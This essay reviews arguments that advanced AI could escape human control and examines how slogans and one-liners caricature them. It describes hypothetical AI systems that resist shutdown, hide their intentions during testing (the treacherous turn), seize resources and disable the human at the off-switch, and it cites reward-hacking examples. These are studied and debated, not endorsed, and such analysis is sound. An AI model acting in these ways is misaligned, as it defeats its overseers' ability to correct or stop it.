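# How caricatures of AI risk arguments affect what AI researchers believe

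## What are the main arguments that AI is dangerous, and what makes a short version a caricature?

AI risk here means the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The worry is about as old as the field. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Philosophers and computer scientists have since turned the worry into arguments with premises. Many people, including AI researchers, meet these arguments in a much shorter form, such as a Terminator joke, a story about a machine that makes paperclips, or a line in an interview.

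AI researchers disagree a good deal about the danger of AI. The doubters may have heard only a crude version of the argument and reasonably rejected it, or they may know the full argument and think it fails. Telling these explanations apart requires the full argument and a way to decide when a short version is no longer the same argument.

### How people could lose control

The best-known argument owes most to three people: Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long at Oxford; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. They arrange it differently, but it comes to roughly this:

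1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals, and that plan and act much better than people do.
2. Being good at reaching goals does not give a system good goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Nobody yet knows how to state completely what people want, or how to make sure that a system has taken on the goal its developers meant.
4. For a great many goals, it helps to keep running, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain resources (instrumental convergence).
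5. A system this capable would have the means to get those things against human opposition.

Therefore such a system could come into conflict with people, and people could lose.

The argument depends on every premise. If AI systems never pursued goals, they would remain tools. If intelligence brought good goals with it, a clever enough system would work out for itself what to leave alone. If developers could set goals reliably, they could choose harmless ones. If different goals did not lead to the same means, a system with a slightly wrong goal would mostly do slightly wrong things. And if a system had no power, it would cause only minor trouble before someone shut it down.

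In these arguments, having a "goal" requires less than it may seem to. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it runs on neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI: people put in an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell adds that nobody has to imagine a machine waking up and inventing its own objectives.

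In their survey of the philosophical debate in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report two reasons to think people would build AI that pursues goals. Goals are useful for complicated work, so developers may build them in on purpose, and training a system to do such work may produce goal pursuit that nobody intended. A more abstract argument appeals to coherence. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel and never getting anywhere better. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would end up acting like the rational agent of economics textbooks, with one consistent set of preferences. Some philosophers, including Bales, think the inference from being hard to exploit to being a consistent maximiser is weaker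 than it seems. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and preferable.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis says that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake (Bostrom, 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles, where almost every point is a possible agent.

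Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis in several ways. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom. He even allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them. The thesis could still be true in that case, since a system might plan superbly and still be unable to grasp those facts. Most important, the thesis is about what is possible, so on its own it doesn't predict the goals of real systems. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, good or bad.

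The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis may hold for intelligence in this narrow sense. But they think a system would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that a system with that ability might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way, and they see no reason to expect that machines would need to.

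### Why not just give it good goals?

Russell answers that people in practice have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, which is why characters in stories who are granted three wishes always use the third to undo the first two. A more capable machine will pursue the incomplete version more effectively.

AI systems have already learned behaviour their developers did not intend, in small cases. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In another experiment, the problem appeared when the environment changed. A system learned to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it picked up shields because they helped against the monsters. When it was put in a place with no monsters, it kept collecting shields. These harmless toy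 failures show that learned behaviour can differ from the intended goal, but not how large the difference would be in a system that understood far more.

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in tests before release would not show that an AI system is safe, because a dangerous system could behave well too. He calls this argument the treacherous turn and sets it out in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, pleasant and profitable, so each improvement in the system looks like good news. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to get away with that, it has a reason to hide the idea and keep behaving well.

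The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that people design AI systems, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. Bales and colleagues call this kind of reply reasonable in principle. However, it depends on developers being able to spot a system's misbehaviour in time.

### Different goals, same means

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals may not be harmless. For example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to get more of them. The robot doesn't have to fear death or like money to have these reasons. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

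Bostrom's later version lists five means that are useful for a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, getting better at thinking, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble later, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

Giving an AI a modest goal does not obviously remove the danger. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if nothing else in its goal competes for those resources.

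He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that partners can trust its promises. One surrounded by rivals of similar strength might not find expansion worthwhile. Others have gone further. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed means and found only some of them plausibly convergent. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because, like its developers, it could not be sure of controlling the goals of the system it created. And Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, points out that safety depends on the goals real systems end up with, which human intentions and training will narrow, so a claim that is true of most possible goals may not apply to them. That seems to me the strongest objection, and Bales and colleagues largely concede it, since they want the arguments to include more about which goals are likely.

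### Whether people would lose

A short version of the argument can easily leave out the premise about power. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) maps the argument of Bostrom's book premise by premise, and lists separately the claim that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring Earth's resources under its control. Someone can accept all the premises about the system's goals and still doubt this one. Bales and colleagues give three ways it could come true. The system might be far more able than people at things like persuasion, finance and weapons research. Very many copies of it might work together. Or people might hand over power because the system is useful.

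Together, these premises lead to Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with humanity until it expects to calculate more digits without humanity. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell compared giving the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than people with starting a chess match against it that people would not win.

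The argument as stated concludes only that AI could cause a catastrophe, and writers disagree about how likely that is. Some of the argument's defenders go much further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, treats extinction as the default outcome. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, questions whether the risk is even that large.

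### Two arguments that take another route

Some people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. They fear that this will happen faster than people can test, understand or correct the results. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or their own improvement, because competing companies and governments may drive the process.

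The argument for an intelligence explosion relies heavily on what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation can design a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself. After 25 generations, the result is nearly eleven times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. The argument needs something closer to the first scenario, and Thorstad thinks the case for proportionality is too weak. Bales and colleagues, who find neither side fully convincing, raise a more basic difficulty. If one can only rank systems as more or less intelligent, "10 per cent more" has no meaning. Even rapid progress would lead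 to catastrophe only if the resulting systems were misaligned, meaning that they do not pursue what their developers or users intend.

Humans could lose influence gradually, without any sudden change. In this scenario, AI systems do more and more of the work in offices, armies and governments because they do it better or more cheaply, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind competitors who do. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, and no system has to deceive or attack anybody. But people have influence partly because institutions need their work, taxes and consent. As that need shrinks, people may become less able to change course. The argument rests on economic and political premises that critics can dispute, namely that competition forces the handover and that people could not reverse it.

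### Summaries, caricatures and straw men

A summary shortens the full argument (the argument as its authors state it, with its premises and qualifications) but keeps what the conclusion depends on. A caricature drops or changes a premise that the conclusion depends on, so someone can refute the caricature without refuting the full argument.

People can state a caricature innocently, whereas a straw man is a way of treating opponents. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) distinguishes two kinds, which *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) describes as a representation form and a selection form. In the representation form, a critic misstates what an opponent argued. In the selection form, the critic reports an argument accurately but picks a weak opponent, and so misstates how strong the other side is. Here, "straw man" means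 a position that no opponent holds, and "weak man" means a position that some opponents hold, treated as though it were the best available.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) illustrates the weak man with a dispute about local food. Supporters say that local food needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less and sustains local farming. A critic shows that the fuel savings from transport are tiny, and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The refutation may be sound, but it addresses only one of the three reasons.

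According to Aikin and Casey, such a distortion is a fallacy when someone uses it to end the discussion early and portray the other side as not worth hearing. Exaggeration can also be useful, as when a music teacher tells a pupil that the violin sounds like a tortured cat. By that standard, a Terminator joke in a lecture may be harmless, but the same joke is a fallacy when it is someone's entire reply.

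A steelman, the reverse of a straw man, is the strongest version of a position that a critic can build, sometimes better than anything its holders said. Aikin and Casey, who call it an iron man, show that it can be unfair to people who answered the original argument. In a 2012 television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan, which is a better claim but a different one. This made the interviewer look ill-informed despite being right about what Cantor had said. The same can happen to critics of AI risk arguments. If someone made a crude argument, a critic who answered it has not attacked a straw man merely because a better argument exists.

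### The dropped-premise test

A short version of an argument is a caricature if it drops or replaces a premise that the conclusion depends on. A summary can leave out examples, dates and technical detail, as well as any premise that the listener will supply.

The test also applies to the doubters' arguments. "They think clever machines are bound to be nice" is a caricature of Müller and Cannon because it leaves out their distinction between skill at planning and the ability to reflect on one's goals, and their whole argument depends on that distinction.

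A very short version of an argument can be fair. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces self-protection to a single conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing no chess, then you should try not to be turned off. That fairly summarizes part of premise 4, but nothing else. His 2008 talk contained a more quotable line, that the robot will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", followed by an explanation in terms of goals and means. Repeated without that explanation, the line becomes a caricature even though the words are Omohundro's own, because it replaces the reasoning with a personality disorder.

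People may react angrily even to a fair summary. Omohundro recalls people at his lectures standing up, red in the face, and others objecting that he was anthropomorphising or that his point applied only to evolved creatures. This is only one speaker's memory of his critics, but it suggests that better wording may not settle the matter.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example appears twice in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Its uses there are fairly clear, though people have since disputed what the story was about. It first appears under the heading that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom says that a superintelligence might have the sole aim of serving humanity, with no wish to rebel. It might equally have an arbitrary aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that aim.

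Later in the paper, Bostrom presents the paperclip example as an accident. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom concludes in the same section that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", so he was not arguing against building it.

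A fair one-sentence summary might be that a machine far better than people at planning, with a goal its makers got wrong and no reason to correct that goal, could take what people need to live, and people might be unable to stop it. "A stupid machine obsessed with paperclips" is a caricature because it describes the machine as stupid, while the argument assumes it plans far better than people do.

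| Premise | Bostrom's 2003 example | "A stupid machine obsessed with paperclips" |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | Outperforms the best human brains in practically every field | Reversed: the machine is stupid |
| Orthogonality | Great intelligence with an arbitrary goal | Lost: the silly goal looks like a lack of intelligence |
| Goals are hard to set | Well-meaning programmers make a mistake | Missing |
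| Instrumental convergence | Resists changes to its goal, turns the Earth into factories | Replaced by an obsession |
| Power | May be able to thwart any interference | Missing |

An easy reply to the short phrase is that people could unplug the machine. That is a good answer if the machine is stupid, but it doesn't yet answer the 2003 example, because someone would still have to show that people could unplug a system that had foreseen the attempt.

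Another common reply is that anything so intelligent would realise how pointless the paperclips are. Whether this reply rests on the caricature depends on what the critic means. If the critic means only that the machine would know what its makers had wanted, the reply fails, because knowing what someone wants is different from having it as a goal. If the critic means that real intelligence brings better goals with it, the reply directly denies the orthogonality thesis, which is a position critics can argue for, as Müller and Cannon do.

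### When ridicule is a fair argument

A critic may also accept the premises for the sake of argument and ridicule the conclusion. This is a reductio, one of the oldest moves in philosophy, which tries to refute a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd. Suppose someone says, "On your premises, a mind able to conquer the planet could use it to make paperclips. I can't believe that, so one of your premises is false." The objection is short and rude, but it addresses the real argument without leaving anything out.

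Defenders then have to show that the outcome does not follow, or that it is strange but not absurd. Bostrom argues the latter. He says the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because people are used to comparing humans with humans, and that the two are very similar when compared with all possible minds. If he is right, the strangeness of a superintelligence that loves paperclips is weak evidence against its possibility. For the reductio to succeed, a critic needs another reason to think that intelligence and goals are linked.

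The treacherous turn argument is open to a stronger reductio. If a safe system and a dangerous one that is biding its time behave alike in every test, then no amount of good behaviour could reassure anyone, and systems already in use might also be biding their time. A defender can reply that good behaviour is still some evidence of safety, though weaker evidence as systems get better at deceiving. That reply weakens the original claim slightly, and only an objection that kept the argument's premises could have drawn it out.

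## How were the arguments reduced to one-liners in talks, interviews and social media?

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known one-line answer to AI risk started out as a longer remark about what to work on. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was at the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave Splinter the February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted one day, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also gave a technical reason, which was that human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. Translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

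Ng gave a shorter version of the remark a year later, at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He added that he didn't mind other people starting committees on the subject, but he didn't want to be on one. In 2015 he was talking about what he could usefully do himself, while the 2016 line is about what anyone should worry about, and people can repeat it without mentioning algorithms.

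Either version is a caricature when used as a refutation. The full argument is about a capable machine whose makers gave it the wrong goal, and "evil" and "killer robots" replace that mistake with a wicked motive. But Ng's main objection was to the timing, and it doesn't depend on the caricature. If nobody knows how a future machine will work, people who try to make it safe now will probably waste their effort. They could work instead on a problem that is already visible, and Ng suggested job losses.

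Russell replied to Ng's Mars line in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start work on a risk depends on how long the preparation takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start. He also thought Ng's analogy was wrong, and compared AI researchers to people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

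The asteroid comparison is slightly unfair, since astronomers would know the asteroid's orbit and Ng's complaint was that nobody knew what to prepare for. However, Ng's objection could hold only for a limited time, which is easier to see in the original interview than in the one-liner. His evidence in the interview was that computers translated badly, which is no longer true.

### A poll that asked about dates

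In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in *MIT Technology Review*. He was responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Etzioni ran his own survey, which had one question, asking when respondents expected superintelligence. 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded that these researchers didn't see a threat.

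One of them was Russell, who replied in the same magazine with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway. Bostrom thought that the researchers in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Unlike Etzioni, he had also asked about harm. Among respondents on a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure does measure worry, but it combines ordinary bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it doesn't show how many of them feared extinction.

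Etzioni's headline changed the argument's first premise from "people will build such systems" to "people will build such systems soon", and the survey then gave evidence against the added claim about timing. Bostrom had written that his case did not assume anyone was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

Etzioni did have reason to ask why newspapers should treat superintelligence as urgent if most of the field thinks it is more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell answered that people take climate change seriously even though its worst effects are decades off, and that experts can be badly wrong about dates. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

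In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but did not concede that his own headline had done so too. He still described his survey as unique data, and he didn't explain why a question about dates should measure belief in a threat.

### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Facebook, has probably done more than anyone to make the doubters' case quotable. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. Intelligence alone "does not generate the drive for domination", any more than horns do. They gave the examples of orangutans,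 which are clever and mostly live alone, and female elephants, which cooperate without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever machines will naturally want to rule. LeCun and Zador even accept the orthogonality thesis in their own words when they write that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and not the goal. But they leave out instrumental convergence, the premise meant to explain how a machine with no drive to rule could still resist people. They also promise in their last paragraph that robots "will remain under our command", which is the point in dispute.

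LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a commenter named Elliot Olds immediately pointed out the missing premise. Russell, Zador and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, and its arguments are much better than the article's.

Russell gave a toy example using a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that change its situation, and some situations bring a reward. In his example, the only reward is for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

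The others' objection is easiest to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The table gives the average score for each choice.

| Version of the example | Leave the human free to act | Stop the human |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's: the button always works and costs nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
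| Zador's objection: people fight back, and the attack fails one time in twenty | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LeCun's objection: designers add a penalty of 10 points for harming a person | 0.99 | −9.00 |
| The same penalty, but the robot can lock the door so that nobody reaches the switch | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan for any real robot, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that you can't refute 2 + 2 = 4 by pointing out that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his own example, but Zador was asking whether the real world resembles that example, which mathematics can't settle.

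LeCun argued that a robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to keep some way of correcting it. He compared warning about robots without safeguards to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person, and that a machine built only to stop a rogue machine would beat it, given similar computing power.

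The brakes are the real objection here, but a penalty deters only the harms that somebody thought to include, as the last row of the table shows. Zador himself had suggested that a very powerful robot needn't kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective by hand.

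LeCun then gave an example of people correcting a bad objective: Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook's system was powerful enough to reach billions of people every day and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since societies always adjust laws and incentives when side effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and that they can no longer correct.

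Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. He also worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. LeCun replied to an earlier version of this worry by saying that without even the beginnings of a design for such machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels".

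Russell had earlier caricatured the argument himself, in a *Vanity Fair* interview that LeCun pasted into the thread. Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that it would kill you if you threatened it on its way to get coffee. His version leaves out Omohundro's condition that such tendencies appear unless someone counteracts them, and it assumes that the machine would be able to kill you. Russell added that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". But LeCun could state the argument accurately, and wrote, "It's not that I don't understand it." He thought the argument would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards.

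Bengio has since become interested in AI systems that make predictions without any goal. He said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should work this way because goals could give it dangerous drives, according to an account quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post about a later dispute between him and LeCun. LeCun and Zador had argued that intelligence doesn't bring drives with it. Bengio's proposal depends on their being right and on developers choosing not to add goals.

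### Is the Terminator comparison so unfair?

People who worry about AI risk and people who doubt it have both complained about the Terminator films. In 2017 LeCun said of the pictures that used to accompany press articles about AI, "It was always Terminator, 100 percent" (The A.V. Club, *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*). A year later Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated articles this way. The journalist Kelsey Piper has said that the films damaged work on AI risk, because people think of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and reasonably find that ridiculous.

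skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who collected the last two remarks, thinks this complaint gets the films wrong. Skynet, the computer system in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate anybody. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission. These are stories about instrumental convergence. LeCun and Zador used the same two films as examples of a survival instinct that machines would have no reason to evolve, but HAL at least has another reason to survive, which is the mission.

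So the comparison keeps more of the argument than a Terminator joke usually does. It includes a capable agent with a reason to resist being switched off and the power to do so. It is weaker on why anyone would build such an agent by mistake. skluug also concedes that the films have time travel and hardly any superintelligence, since people and machines fight on fairly equal terms.

skluug suggests a shorter summary, that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. This is easy to remember, but whether it passes the dropped-premise test depends on the listener. Someone who already sees why different goals could lead to a fight will supply the missing step. LeCun and Zador's readers might not, because they have just read that a machine without a drive to dominate has no reason to start one.

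skluug's other point is about honesty. If somebody asks whether AI could really turn on humanity as it does in the film, and you think it could, "it's not like Terminator" is a misleading answer, even if you say it only to avoid sounding silly.

### What Russell heard at conferences

Russell's article came out around the same time as the Facebook exchange and lists a few dismissals he had read or heard at conferences. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. A third was that nothing physical can be infinite, so intelligence can't be either. Russell said these hardly deserved refutation, and it's difficult to disagree. But he didn't name the speakers, and readers can't tell whether the remarks were serious arguments or casual jokes. Listing an opponent's worst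 remarks also makes it easy to build a weak man, where the weakest arguments are treated as representative.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still largely control what happens to chimpanzees. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said, "If you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars". Etzioni had compared fears of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Neither remark addresses a premise of the argument for AI risk. Russell, who has spent his career in AI, asks whether nuclear safety engineers are against electricity.

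Russell isn't always careful with his opponents' words either. A report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, stated that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He took this to mean that serious researchers were calling human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and he suspected tribalism. His reading drops the "probably" and turns a sentence about a race of robots into a claim about all AI.

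According to Russell, the most common response among AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off". He replies that a superintelligent system would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it, so people could no more switch it off than they could beat a champion Go program by just putting stones on the right squares. This is a strong reply if the machine is superintelligent and already has some means of acting in the world, but people who use the one-liner usually assume, as with the paperclip machine, that the machine is stupid.

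Four AI researchers made a much better version of this argument in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading figures, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no argument, so readers had to supply their own. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips, data centres and cables. They argued that a system that destroyed humanity would destroy its own support, unless people had already automated mining, shipping, chip-making and construction. That automation would take a long time, and people could stop at any of its thousands of steps.

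This objection accepts superintelligence for the sake of argument and attacks the premise about power. A defender can answer that a system could cooperate until the automation was finished, or persuade people to do the work. Richards and colleagues consider the second reply and recommend tackling the manipulation and scams that AI already makes possible. That seems sensible, but training people to spot today's scams might not protect them from a system far more persuasive than any human. Competition could also lead people to pass each checkpoint without stopping, as in the argument about gradual loss of influence.

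The same four researchers also rebut the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill off many animals cleverer than plants. People do make this claim about species, so the rebuttal isn't aimed at a straw man. But the claim isn't part of the full argument, and the reply about power stations and chip factories is a far stronger objection.

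### "Denialist" and "doomer"

Some people who worry about AI risk have moved from criticising doubters' arguments to questioning their motives. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares what he calls AI risk denialism to climate change denial and warns that it could be just as harmful. He compares the industry to tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe. He also quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

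People who repeat the label tend to leave out Yampolskiy's caveats. He calls the doubters "very smart, ethical human beings". He wants to keep "denial" for people who reject even the risks from existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. He also uses the category "Skeptics of Strawman" for people who reject AI risk because they have met only weak arguments for it.

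Without those qualifications, "denialist" caricatures the doubters. Climate deniers have to explain away measurements, whereas the dispute about superintelligence is mostly about premises. Müller and Cannon, for example, reject one of those premises after discussing it at length. The consensus that doubters supposedly deny is also a problem, because Yampolskiy defines it as the consensus of the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they were already worried.

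The claim about salaries is partly right. AI researchers have careers, shares and reputations at stake, and this probably sometimes affects their judgment. But those interests don't show whether a particular objection is wrong. Of the four researchers who made the point about power stations and chip factories, one is a vice president at Google and three work at universities in Montreal, and the argument is equally good or bad whichever of them makes it. People who study AI risk for a living also depend on others taking the risk seriously, so dismissing doubters over a conflict of interest would mean dismissing many of the people who are worried too.

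Critics have also insulted people who worry about AI risk. Yampolskiy lists dozens of the terms they have used, including "luddite", "paranoid", "technopanic", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". The insult that has lasted is "doomer". In the 2000s it was used for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and by 2023 it was a common name for anyone who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Some of them cheerfully call themselves doomers.

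The word "doomer" conveys a person's mood rather than the probability they give to catastrophe. It covers both Yudkowsky, who expects extinction by default, and Carlsmith, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent, though on his original figure it might well not happen. Somebody who thinks the chance is 2 per cent, and that this is too high a risk to accept, may get the same label while being almost sure that things will turn out fine. Showing that doom is unlikely would refute Yudkowsky but not this third person, who already thinks it is unlikely.

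A more serious criticism related to this label is the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Richards and colleagues say that arguments about AI extinction work the same way when people multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm. They add that anyone who really accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. This is a fair reductio against someone who argues that any chance above zero is enough, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, whose estimate is about one in nine or higher. A critic of his argument has to show that the estimate is wrong.

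### "Surrendering human free will"

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reduced a different argument, about whether people should willingly hand decisions to AI, to the headline "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will". The story itself, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* by Mills (2026), described a narrower view. Unnamed sources had told Mills that many people at Anthropic thought humans should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. The story mentioned free will in the next sentence, where critics said this would be a slippery slope to forfeiting it.

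Mills had collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei made a limited recommendation, telling *The New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. In an essay that year he sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

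Mills's sources went further than Amodei. They said some employees agreed that people would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases people should. Those are separate claims, because someone can expect a handover and still dread it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the view "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and added that people don't always think it's good.

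The headline's phrase "surrendering human free will" leaves out two conditions of the argument. As Mills explains it, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it make decisions becomes irrational or even unethical. This applies only if AI has been shown to be better, and only to the decisions where it has. The headline also presents the outcome that critics think would eventually follow as what the other side wants.

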